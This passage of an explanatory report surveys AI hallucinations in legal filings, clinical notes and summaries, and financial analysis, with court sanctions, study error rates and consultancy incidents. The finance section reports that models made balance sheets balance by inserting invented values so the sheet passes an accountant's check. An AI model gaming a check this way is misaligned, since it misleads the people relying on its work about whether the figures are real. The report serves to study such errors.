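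That standard covers the first two kinds of mistake in Hicks's table, and the requirement of a basis in existing law covers the third. The signer has to check every authority for all three, and Yuvaraj expects this work to cancel out much of the time AI saves. A lawyer who finds a false citation after filing should tell the court, since quietly dropping it leaves it in the document the judge already has.

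Penalties vary widely. In 20 of the 50 January decisions, the court gave a warning and nothing more, and nine entries list no sanction at all. At the other end:

- A Florida federal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.
- A Massachusetts federal court referred a lawyer to the bar.
- An Arizona federal court struck out a brief and revoked the lawyer's permission to appear in the case.
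- A court in Nazareth refused to award legal costs to a party that had won.
- A Tel Aviv court dismissed the claim.

Intent and care affect the penalty. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration included a non-existent case that came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The court accepted that the error was inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions, because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. The ruling suggests that a lawyer who can show a reasonable process is better placed than one who cannot explain where a case came from, though it does not make using a commercial tool a general defence.

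Sharp warned that presenting false material as genuine could be contempt of court or, in the worst cases, perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judges in both English cases referred the lawyers to their regulators and took no further action. New Zealand's Supreme Court gave a similar warning about contempt in June 2026, according to LawFuel's *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide* (2026).

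When a court dismisses a claim or withholds costs because a lawyer cited a source without opening it, the client may be penalized for the lawyer's mistake. Needlessly conceding a point can harm the client just as much without breaking any rule about citations. It falls under the lawyer's ordinary duty of competence, and the judge may never know that there was a better argument to make.

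## Errors in medical work

Medical errors are harder to count than legal ones. When a lawyer cites an invented case, a judge may describe the error in a public decision, but an invented symptom goes into a confidential record, where the next doctor may take it for a colleague's observation. Most of the evidence on medical errors therefore comes from tests, surveys and reviews of drafts. AI use is already widespread among physicians. An American Medical Association survey cited in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) put adoption at 81%.

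### How an error reaches a patient

Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that in one cardiology clinic, after a patient had described their cancer history, a draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". If the cardiologist had signed it, other doctors could have read it as a specialist's recommendation. Wrongly recording that something is absent can be just as dangerous. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes simulated medication histories in which a scribe recorded "nil known" for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

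A language model's mistake about treatment can end up in a patient's prescription. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, reproduce a question about a woman with suspected Lyme disease who is 28 weeks pregnant. The model tested chose tetracycline, an antibiotic doctors normally avoid in pregnancy, although amoxicillin is safe and effective. The paper also illustrates a case in which a model prescribes amoxicillin to someone whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. There the model may have correct information about the drug but fail to account for the allergy, so a checker needs the patient's chart as well as a drug reference.

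A model can draw a false conclusion about cause from true facts. Enalapril, a blood pressure drug, often causes a cough. In September 2025, the doctor Peter Farag tested eight models on the case of a patient whose cough had begun before they started the drug, according to HLTH (2026). *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* reports that models attributed the cough to enalapril, and that some recommended stopping it. A patient who followed that advice would lose a treatment they needed and still have the cough. One case cannot give an error rate, but it shows why a checker should check the order of events before accepting a cause.

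A diagnosis that a model settles on too early is the hardest error to spot. Suppose a 58-year-old man has chest pain after moving furniture. A model diagnoses a strained muscle and recommends rest, but not the ECG and blood test that could reveal a heart attack. Every sentence in its answer may be true. The checker has to identify the test result that would rule out the most dangerous alternative, and find out whether anyone has obtained it.

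### A dose calculated from the wrong unit

Suppose a drug reference gives a dose of 10 mg per kilogram, and the patient weighs 154 pounds, or about 70 kg. The correct dose is about 700 mg. A model that treats 154 as kilograms gets 1,540 mg, which is 2.2 times the intended dose.

The dosing rule and the multiplication are both correct, so running the calculation as code would confirm 1,540 mg. That dose would not look absurd, because some adults weigh 154 kg. To catch the error, someone has to check the weight and its unit against the chart. Comparing the result with the drug's maximum dose may also help, if the drug has one below 1,540 mg.

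Language models can get a patient's weight wrong. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), one summary gave a patient's weight as 93 kg when the record contained a different value. For a drug dosed at 10 mg per kg, a doctor using that summary would calculate a dose of 930 mg, based on the wrong weight. The study's 103 summaries had an average factual score of 0.992 out of 1, so a nearly perfect average does not rule out an error that affects a dose.

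### What Kim and colleagues found

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models, some general and some trained on medical text, on the seven tasks in their benchmark, Med-HALT. Three test reasoning by asking the model to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, to recognise that none of the options is right, or to recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of published papers, for example by giving a title and asking for the link.

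Prompting the models to reason in steps reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the benefit was widespread, but it does not show how large the reductions were. Physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to errors in causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The enalapril error would belong in that group. The physicians' finding also fits the earlier evidence from mathematics that models often get a fact wrong in a chain of reasoning even though they can state it correctly on its own.

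The general models did better than the medical ones. In an earlier version of the paper, two medical models, PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, had hallucination rates of around 60%. Both were adaptations of Meta's LLaMA, which was already an old model at the time, so the result shows that medical training did not make up for a weak base model. It is weak evidence about how a medical product built on a current model would perform.

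In the earlier version, seven physicians also marked errors in five models' answers to questions about 20 published hospital cases. GPT-4o had hallucination rates of 24.6% when putting events in order and 18.7% when interpreting laboratory results, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no hallucinations when suggesting diagnoses. But the prompts for that last task already contained the history and the test results. The task never required choosing what evidence to request, so it could not detect a diagnosis made too early.

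The annotators often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the level of risk. In one case, one annotator objected that the model had left out a stomach bypass operation, another that it had ignored the timing of two visits, and a third that it had misplaced findings in the timeline. The 64–72% range is therefore better read as "most" than as a precise share.

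None of the 11 models is newer than 2025. Many current models reason without being told to, so a doctor today may gain little from adding "Let's think step by step". A model with a search tool can also look up a paper's title, so the memory tasks are less relevant. Readers can't infer from this study how often current models make medical errors, or whether most of those errors are still causal and temporal mistakes.

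Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians about their experience with hallucinations. The project page for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* gives an earlier count of 75 professionals, mostly with medical degrees or doctorates, who answered between September and December 2024. Many respondents had encountered hallucinations in work such as literature reviews and clinical decisions, and said they cross-checked sources or asked colleagues.

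Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. People who had noticed hallucinations may also have been more willing to respond. Most importantly, the survey measured whether clinicians had encountered errors, which depends on how much they used the tools and how carefully they checked for them, so it cannot provide an error rate for the tools of 2024, let alone those of 2026.

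### Notes drafted from a consultation

A scribe can mishear, misread or add something nobody said. The cardiology clinic's scribe turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. That mistake is easy to spot, but those in the simulated medication histories were more plausible. They included a strength of 160 mg instead of 145 mg, and solifenacin in place of dutasteride in a combination product.

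That scribe used video as well as sound, and got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. Of these errors, 36 were false entries and ten were omissions. The false entries varied widely in importance. Nine were dates of birth, which matter mainly for identifying the patient, while eight were drug names and eight were drug strengths or forms.

In an outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those staff said they saw them frequently. The hallucinations included drugs, allergies, weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. One doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". A scribe tool meant only to record the doctor's reasoning can thus introduce a diagnosis into the record.

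The largest manual evaluation of such notes, by Asgari and colleagues, covered 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the evaluation's hallucination rate as 1.47% and its omission rate as 3.45%. Clinicians judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment.

A hallucination rate looks much lower per sentence than per note. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one, and about 18% contain a serious one. Real errors probably cluster, so more notes would have none and some would have several.

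*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reached a more favourable conclusion about a rollout in one medical group. Doctors there considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it, and they found hallucinations and omissions infrequent. But they were auditing their own notes, so they could easily have missed the same errors twice. Good writing can also make errors harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of this technology, finds that AI-written notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, although some contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

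### Summaries of hospital records

Summarising an existing record differs from taking notes because the doctor may never have met the patient, and so may be unable to compare the draft with memory. In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint on the use of Epic IP Insights, a generative AI tool inside the Epic records system, at a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the study.

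The tool had produced 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into single claims and checks them. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinated, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

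The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five test summaries and disagreed on about nine. Assuming the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and nearer 15% if all were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to give much confidence in either figure.

Yesil Science gives no omission rate. It reports that the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average, but this doesn't show how much important information the tool left out. Hospital notes repeat a lot of information, so a tool could skip many of them without losing anything important, or miss the only one that mentioned an allergy. When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

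By contrast, *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that clinicians who looked at 147 AI-generated chart summaries flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. Bodanki and colleagues' detector flagged roughly 200 times as many hallucinations per summary. Both studies concern summaries built into Epic, though the two products may differ. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap, because the detector tests every claim, whereas a clinician is likely to flag what looks wrong or important.

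The definition of a hallucination matters as much, because it can greatly change the measured rate. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested notes that a model had written from 100 consultations. An automated judge that accepted only what the speakers had literally said put the hallucination rate at 35.2%. When the judge also accepted reasonable clinical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. These similar rates do not prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

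Kim and colleagues give the example of a patient who denied having edema, or fluid swelling, and whose summary stated that she denied leg swelling. They class this as a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body, but many doctors would accept the summary's wording.

An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), measured both hallucinations and omissions in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. It found that 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something relevant, and only 33% were free of all errors. The table lists these results with the others, but the denominators differ too much for a ranking.

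| Evaluation | Unit | Invented or wrong | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, drafted notes | Sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Vision-enabled scribe | Data points | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, emergency summaries | Summaries with at least one error | 42% | 47% |
| Chart summaries cited in *OmitEHR* | Errors flagged in 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |
| Bodanki and colleagues, Epic IP Insights | Claims | 11.79% | Not given |

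Omissions were more common than hallucinations in three of the four evaluations that measured both. Omissions are also harder to notice, especially for a doctor who reads the summary instead of the record.

### Comparison with doctors' own notes

Most of these studies count only the AI's errors, so they cannot show whether patients would be safer without it. Doctors' notes also contain errors. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that existing documentation in intensive care is error-prone and that omissions are particularly common.

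A pilot led by NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared hospital summaries that began as AI drafts with summaries written by physicians for 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts, yet junior doctors had edited a smaller share of the AI text. Light editing is therefore poor evidence of a good draft, although vendors and hospitals can measure it easily. The same pattern appeared in the trials of doctors who followed wrong diagnostic advice.

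In a Stanford study of 384 hospital discharges, physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final summaries, and burnout fell, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). More than 65% of clinicians believed they had saved time. TechTarget reports that the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes per summary and was not statistically significant. A draft may make the work less tiring even if checking it takes about as long as writing. The researchers considered the tool's high omission rate its biggest problem.

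### Patients who consult chatbots

Results from clinicians' tools do not apply to patients who use a chatbot alone. A doctor can check an answer against an examination, a chart and years of training, but a patient often has only the answer. The patient also may not know which symptoms are important enough to mention, so a model that does well on complete written cases may do worse on a patient's partial account.

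*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". The test questions may be harder than the ones patients usually ask, and the figure does not measure how many people would act on a bad answer.

In the enalapril case, a doctor who reads the advice to stop the drug can check when the cough began and ignore the advice, but a patient can stop taking the tablets the same day without telling anyone. Someone using a chatbot at home can reduce the risk by giving dates, current drugs and allergies, and by asking what else could explain the symptoms. They should still speak to a doctor or pharmacist before starting, stopping or changing a medicine, and seek urgent care for severe or sudden symptoms.

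Patients also receive AI text through their doctors, who may use a model to draft replies to messages. Patients have good reason to assume that a doctor has checked these replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on real messages, 65% of them from people over 55. The researchers have not yet measured how long doctors spend correcting the drafts.

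### From a wrong sentence to an injury

An error in a draft harms a patient only if it survives review, someone acts on it, and the action causes injury. Most studies examine only the first stage and ask doctors to estimate the rest. In the emergency department study, the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. Only three errors were rated as possibly causing permanent harm or worse, but those three matter more to a hospital than the average.

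*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* used a similar scale. Physicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They had used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months but assessed only 356, so they could easily have missed a rare and dangerous error.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that human review failed to catch some AI errors before emergency discharge papers reached patients. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the errors reached patients, but it does not show that anyone was injured.

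To measure harm, researchers would have to follow patients whose records contained an AI error and compare them with similar patients whose records did not. A hallucination rate of 12% does not mean that 12% of patients are harmed. Injuries may also go unreported, because a patient harmed when a summary omitted an allergy may never learn that software wrote the summary.

### What developers and clinicians must do

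In the United States, a developer's duties depend largely on what the software is for. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it serves health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients does not qualify for this exclusion. A device may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale.

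Code Labs Academy's *Evaluating Hallucinations and Clinical Safety in LLM‑Generated Summaries of Electronic Health Records* advises developers to expect more scrutiny as their software guides action more directly. A summary of past events may therefore face lighter rules than a tool that recommends stopping enalapril. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a summary that leaves out the date when a cough began can lead a doctor to the same wrong decision as a faulty recommendation could.

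A persuasive reasoning chain is not enough to meet the requirement for an independent review, because it may not reflect what determined the model's answer. To review the answer, a doctor needs the chart entries, the guideline and the dose calculation, and enough time to look at them.

Hospitals receive much of this software without separately deciding to buy it. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) estimates that 70 to 80% of hospitals' AI deployments arrive as features already switched on in their records system. It also finds almost no systematic evaluation of hallucinations and omissions across the five most widely used vendors. IdemLabs argues for outside audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a hospital can check the claim by asking its vendor for error rates on records like its own. Garewal also describes certification rules from the Joint Commission, which accredits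 American hospitals.

The clinician is responsible for an individual note. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain accountable for care in which they use AI. The cardiologists whose scribe invented the chemotherapy advice also say that the clinician is "fully responsible for what is signed".

A doctor with a minute to review a draft should start with the entries that can change treatment: allergies, drugs, doses, weights with their units, and the dates on which symptoms and treatments began. The best time to review a draft from a consultation is before seeing the next patient, while the doctor still remembers what was said. To check a summary of someone else's notes, the doctor has to open the original entry for each fact that affects the decision, and look in the allergy list, the medication list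 and recent results for anything the summary left out.

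## Errors in financial work

Many steps in financial reasoning use published numbers. A company's annual report gives its revenue, debt and cash flow, so a checker can often compare a model's figure with the original. But the same report may show revenue for three years and five regions, and a model can copy a real number from the wrong year or region.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One model took two percentages from a company's revenue breakdown, 70% for one year and 65% for the next, but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. Both numbers appear in the filings, so a checker who only searched for them would have passed the answer. Another model attributed one company's improved cash position to a different company. A third invented the figures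 for a current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) and reported the opposite of the true trend.

Models make other errors in spreadsheets. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, had models build complete financial forecasts and valuations. The models sometimes linked a projection to the wrong year or typed in a fixed number where a formula belonged, so the result would not update. They also often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, made-up values. Accountants check that assets equal liabilities plus equity, but a sheet balanced with an invented number passes that check and is still wrong.

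### One wrong input in a valuation

A valuation shows how far a single false input can move a result. Investors value future cash at less than cash today. At a discount rate of 8%, a payment of 100 due in a year is worth 100/1.08, or about 93, now. If next year's cash flow is *C*, and it grows at a rate *g* forever, then at a discount rate *r* the whole series is worth

*V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

With *C* = 100, *r* = 8% and *g* = 2%, the business is worth about 1,667. The table shows what happens when a model makes one mistake. The alternative figures are invented.

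| Mistake | Calculation | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0.06 | 1,667 | |
| False input: growth of 3% | 100 / 0.05 | 2,000 | +20% |
| Wrong period: an old cash flow of 90 | 90 / 0.06 | 1,500 | −10% |
| Wrong row: profit of 130 instead of cash flow | 130 / 0.06 | 2,167 | +30% |
| Wrong formula: growth left out | 100 / 0.08 | 1,250 | −25% |
| Wrong unit: thousands read as millions | 100,000 / 0.06 | 1,666,667 | 1,000 times too high |

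Only the wrong formula is an invalid step. In the other rows the arithmetic is valid, so running it as code would give the same wrong value. The unit error is the largest but also the easiest to notice, whereas a value of 2,000 looks as reasonable as 1,667.

A 10% error in the cash flow changes the value by 10%, but an error in the growth rate can change it much more, because the formula divides by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. At 5% growth the business is worth 3,333, and at 6% it is worth 5,000, so one percentage point now adds 50%. If the amounts are in millions, the original one-point error changes the value by 333 million, and almost any check of the growth rate would cost less than that.

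When a language model's valuation assumes 3% growth in all future years, a checker can't look up the true rate in a filing but can find out where the 3% came from. If the model attributes it to a company forecast that gives 2%, the 3% is a hallucinated fact. If the model chose the rate itself, it is a judgement that someone has to defend, and the valuation should also show the result at other rates.

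### Scores on analysts' tasks

Early tests mostly covered facts and calculations from a single filing. FinanceBench (2023) had more than 10,000 questions and answers on SEC filings, and GPT-4 Turbo's results on it were mixed, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026). Later tests require a model to find the documents itself and combine them.

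*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tested language models on 537 questions written by finance professionals. The models could search the web and the SEC's database. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%. It took about three minutes per question, compared with 17 minutes for an expert.

In *Finance Agent v2*, a harder version of Vals AI's benchmark, an answer scores zero if it misses any fact that the graders consider essential. In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. The best models met every criterion on only about 46% of questions. The best scores exceeded 70% on summaries and simple calculations from filings, but were at most 23% on financial modelling and on comparing the prices paid in past takeovers.

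Models lose some marks because of disputes about the question. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. A model gave the company-wide ratios that decide this, 86.2% and 91.9%, and concluded that Centene owed nothing at that level, but added that some of its individual plans had paid rebates. The answer lost marks because the graders wanted a plain "no" for both years, though an analyst might have preferred the longer answer.

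Krumdick and colleagues set longer tasks, such as valuing a takeover of the games company Electronic Arts. Experts built ten of these models by hand, taking 18.3 hours each on average, and other experts graded the results:

| | Average score | Average time | Quicker to rebuild than to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 1.0 hour | 2 of 10 |
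| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.7 hours | 6 of 10 |

Grading took over 2.5 hours per task, which gives a rough idea of how long a careful review takes. A firm that used GPT-5.4, reviewed each output for 2.5 hours and rebuilt two in ten from scratch would spend about six hours per task, plus the time to repair the other eight, so it could still save a lot of time. With Opus 4.6, reviewing and rebuilding alone would take over 13 hours per task. Ten tasks are too few for precise figures, and newer models have replaced both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

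The most recent scores come from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, in which a model receives the source files and builds a spreadsheet that would take an expert at least five hours. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.9%, on a version of the test that Vals AI has since replaced. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data but 70% on discounted cash flow valuations. Vals AI explains that a valuation is one long chain of calculations, so an early error affects the later steps, while an error in a summary does not spread.

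A language model used to grade financial work is likely to give generous marks. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, an AI judge consistently gave models higher scores than the human experts did, even when it had detailed instructions.

### Finding the figure and using it

A wrong answer can come from failing to find the right passage or from misusing it. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving models the right passages in one test and passages from a search system in another. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers, with the best search method for each row.

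| Question | Human experts | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, searched passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage of one filing | 92.4% | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Comparing companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| One company over several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck. Search explains most of the difference between the last two columns, although GPT-5 could also search the web in the first test, and the second test used fewer questions. But even with the right passages, GPT-5 scored 39 to 49 points below the experts. That gap is larger than the difference between the two columns, and better search would not close it.

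Many of those failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. On single passages, 41% of GPT-5's answers were partly correct and 15% were wrong. On comparisons between companies, 29% were wrong.

The type of search also affects which errors occur. For questions about several years, a keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, while a search by meaning did so 74.7% of the time. Paragraphs from successive annual reports often mean nearly the same thing, so a search by meaning can easily return one from the wrong year. Such a system should filter passages by company and year before ranking them.

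The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* gives models the documents they need, so the errors it measures come from steps after the search. When Fable 5.1 built spreadsheets from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong value. This is the valuation error from the table above, repeated across a whole spreadsheet. One bad input can make dozens of later numbers fail, so the 36% failure rate is not the share of inputs that were wrong.

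A checker therefore needs to consult the original filing. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested this by corrupting the evidence behind financial answers. A check that used the same evidence as the original answer caught 35% of the resulting errors, while one that traced the evidence to an independent source caught 77%. With a reasoning model, the figures were 68% and 90%. The study describes its results as an upper bound, so real checks will probably catch fewer errors.

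### Consultants' reports with false sources

The best-documented incidents involve the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. In July 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

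An academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who asked the department about them. Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, emailed the questions to Deloitte and asked for a reply the same day. The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, and the Department of Finance also began asking questions.

Deloitte (2025) admitted in its letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not mention AI. It refunded over A$97,000 of a contract of about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

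In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes how GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, examined the KPMG report's 45 citations. Only five accurately identified real sources, according to *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (InternetUA, 2026). Another 28 combined real names or titles with altered or invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but several organisations named in KPMG's report also objected.

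KPMG withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). KPMG had written that the airline Emirates had a chatbot that changed bookings by itself, but InternetUA describes it as a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not do so. Before KPMG withdrew the report, some of its false claims had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini, where other people could reuse them.

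In July 2026 PwC became the fourth of the Big Four firms caught publishing such material, according to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). PwC's reports on the Middle East cited made-up sources, and one web address ended in "chatgpt.com".

All of these are advisory reports, not company valuations or audit opinions, and none led to a recorded loss on a trade or a loan. The benchmarks don't measure losses either. Together, the reports and benchmarks show that models make financial errors and that large firms sometimes publish false sources without checking them, but they are very weak evidence of how much money such errors have cost investors or lenders.

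### Why fewer errors may come to light

Unlike an opponent in court, a consultant's client has little reason to look for errors. The client has usually paid for the report to avoid doing the research, and may keep it private. Outsiders who knew the subject found the errors in the Deloitte and KPMG reports because those reports were public, but no such readers see an internal investment memo.

Financial errors can also be harder to recognise. A cited case either exists or doesn't, but two competent analysts can value the same company at 1,667 and 2,000. If the investment later does badly, the cause may be the false growth rate, a recession or bad luck, and perhaps nobody will check the spreadsheet to find out.

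In some financial work, as in court, someone else has a reason to look for errors. The buyer and seller of a company may each build a valuation, and an auditor may test the figures in the company's accounts. Errors should be more likely to surface in those settings. The comparison with courts is based on these incentives to check the work, not on measured detection rates.

### What a regulator expects firms to record

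FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, addressed generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's existing rules, including those on supervision, record-keeping, communications and fair dealing, apply to AI as they do to any other tool. A firm must have a reasonable system for supervising its business, so it can't excuse an error by blaming the model. The most common use among FINRA's members is summarising documents and extracting information from them, work in which a model can copy a figure from the wrong year.

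FINRA suggests that firms:

- test a model's accuracy and reliability, then keep monitoring it in use
- store prompts and outputs
- record which version of a model they used and when
- have people review outputs and regularly check them for errors.

These suggestions create no new legal requirements, and they apply only to FINRA's members. Auditors, banks and consultancies answer to other bodies.

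FINRA warns that the many steps an AI agent takes can make a result hard to trace. A log of prompts and outputs only partly solves this, because the providers of many hosted models do not return the full reasoning. For a valuation, the firm should also record the filing, page, period and unit behind each input. If someone later finds that the 3% growth rate was false, the firm can look for every other valuation that used it.
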